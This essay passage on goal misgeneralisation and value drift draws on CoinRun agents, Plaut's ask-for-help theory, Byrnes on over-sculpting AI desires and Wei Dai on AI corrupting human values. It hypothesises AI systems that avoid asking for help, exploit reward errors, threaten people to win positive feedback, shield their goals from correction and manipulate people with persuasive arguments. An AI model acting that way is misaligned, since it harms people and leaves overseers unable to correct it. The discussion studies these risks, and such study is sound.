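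The theory is more encouraging than the experiments. Plaut and his colleagues prove that an agent with access to a mentor can learn to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes can't be undone. For example, it might make 100 requests in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in its first million, so the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. However, the proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. A CoinRun level with the coin moved looks almost the same as a familiar level but requires a different action. The guarantee helps here only if the similarity measure gives proper weight to the coin, which the CoinRun agents had not learned to do.

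An agent with the wrong goal might not ask for help. Suppose it earns 10 points for reaching the right object, earns nothing for reaching the wrong one, and loses 1 point for asking. An agent that gives its best guess a probability *p* expects 10*p* points from acting alone and 9 from asking, so it asks only if *p* is below 0.9. If it is 99% sure that it should go to the wall, it will go without asking. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent might avoid asking, but he sees asking for help as part of training, which should leave the agent uncertain about its objective and so give it a reason to ask.

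People seem to respond quickly to visible signs of danger, as the students who visited the deprived area of Newcastle may have done when they saw its streets. But a trader sees no such signs when she arrives in a port with clean quays, where well-dressed merchants greet her just as people did at home. She may be as confident as the agent running past the coin, and she may also be too proud to ask.

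### Learning again after the move

Losing money gives the trader feedback from the new environment that can change what she wants, which the CoinRun agent usually lacks. She can also think about why she dealt on trust and whether she still wants to. By contrast, most language models have weights that stay fixed while people use the models. A customer's complaint may enter the text a model is working from, but it does not change the weights, and the model may lose it when the conversation ends. Anthropic's shopkeeper improved partly because people gave it new tools and procedures.

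This division of labour lets a developer correct a fault once, test the correction and give it to every copy of the model, whereas every newcomer to the port may have to lose her own money to learn the same lesson. But somebody must first notice the fault, and until then every copy has it.

An AI system can also keep learning in its new environment. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any information about reward. In a level where an ordinary agent got stuck, this agent went back for the coin. Continued learning can therefore help without new rewards, at least when the original training contains enough information about what earned reward.

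More learning does not always improve a goal. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers a hypothetical future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. One learning process improves its understanding of the world, and another adjusts its desires to fit a reward function. Stopping the second process too early may leave the AI with a misgeneralised goal, but continuing it fits the desires ever more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to threaten people to get it.

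A reward function that is nearly always right does not remove the danger, because an agent can choose which situations it gets into. Suppose the rewards are wrong in only one kind of situation out of a hundred, but are highest there. An agent that learns this will spend as much time as it can in that kind of situation.

The trader faces the same dilemma. She will soon be ruined if she learns nothing from her losses, but if profit alone shapes her desires, she may learn to cheat newcomers to the port herself. Diplomats from honest countries may have changed in a similar but milder way in New York, where their parking violations increased the longer they stayed. Whether such a change improves a person's values or makes them worse depends on the reference objective.

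Byrnes doubts that stopping the learning process early would always work, because the desire we want may not come first. "Do not get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "do not mislead people", because getting caught has immediate consequences. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire. He thinks updating some desires in some situations but not in others is more promising, though he offers no complete plan.

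His example is human compassion. He thinks we learn to care about people largely when they are in front of us, but don't unlearn it when they are away. If we did, every secret chance to profit at an absent friend's expense would weaken our concern for that friend. The same kind of protection can preserve a mistake. A person whose fear is triggered by the mere thought of spiders may remain afraid after thousands of harmless encounters, because the fear itself seems to confirm the danger. The trader's son might need something like the gradual exposure that therapists use for phobias. Access to work may have given some asylum seekers in Switzerland that kind of exposure.

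An agent might also protect its desires from change. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to acquire a desire for them. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise preserve its goals by avoiding experiences that would change them, or by altering its own learning process. Developers would welcome this if the goals were good, but it would make bad goals much harder to correct.

Even a fixed desire can go wrong, because new situations may make the concept behind it unclear. Suppose developers give an AI a fixed desire for human flourishing. A new technology may fit some of what we mean by "flourishing" and conflict with the rest. According to Byrnes, a person in doubt can imagine the case from several angles and consult her own moral feelings each time. An AI without such feelings would have to extend the concept in some other way, perhaps one we would find appalling.

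A reader of his essay replied that models like Claude already reason about unusual cases using moral intuitions learned from human writing and later training. The reader also thinks Byrnes gives too much credit to innate feelings. For most of history, people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer without objecting to slavery, so much of our present compassion must have come from culture and argument. I find this persuasive about people, but it makes the human parallel less comforting, because people had feedback and the ability to reflect for centuries and still failed to correct a terrible mistake.

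### Can people keep up?

Reflection takes time, and AI may leave people less of it. Wei Dai argues that human values may also fail outside the conditions in which people formed them. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could cause this by giving people new powers faster than they could adapt morally. Their values might then no longer apply, or might lead to almost random answers.

Dai describes several ways this could happen. An AI that looks for whatever we like most may find something that overwhelms one part of our motivation, as addictive games do now. If we ask it for moral arguments, it may produce one that is extremely persuasive but wrong. Other AI systems could deliberately manipulate us, and Dai thinks they would have an advantage over systems that tried to protect us. A manipulator can easily check whether its target has accepted a belief, but a defender has to distinguish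 manipulation from useful information.

One reply is that people can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when their quick reactions no longer apply. Such reasoning has worked fairly well in a world very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai answers that reasoning may lead only a minority of people to the right conclusion, and only slowly, and that feeling and reasoning can both err in the same direction. Another reader, who trusts reflection less than Dai does, argues that if a grand theory of society implies that we should kill a whole class of people, the feeling that this is wrong may be our best protection.

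Both replies suggest slowing down the changes that affect people's values most, so that people have time to check their feelings and arguments against each other. That would delay benefits as well as harms, and it would help only if people used the time well. The history of slavery suggests that they may need a long time. Contraception is a partial parallel because it spread much faster than natural selection could respond. Culture can adapt faster than natural selection, but we don't know whether it can keep up with AI.

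Success is also hard to define. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* argues that AI systems will inevitably influence the values of people living among them, and that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. An AI told to preserve the values people would have had without it would find those values harder to work out over time.

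We can avoid part of this difficulty by judging how a change came about instead of where it led. If the trader's granddaughter changes her mind about promises after hearing the best objections and thinking for as long as she likes, she may well have learned something. She has much less reason to trust the change if it happened because an AI tried a thousand arguments on her until one worked.
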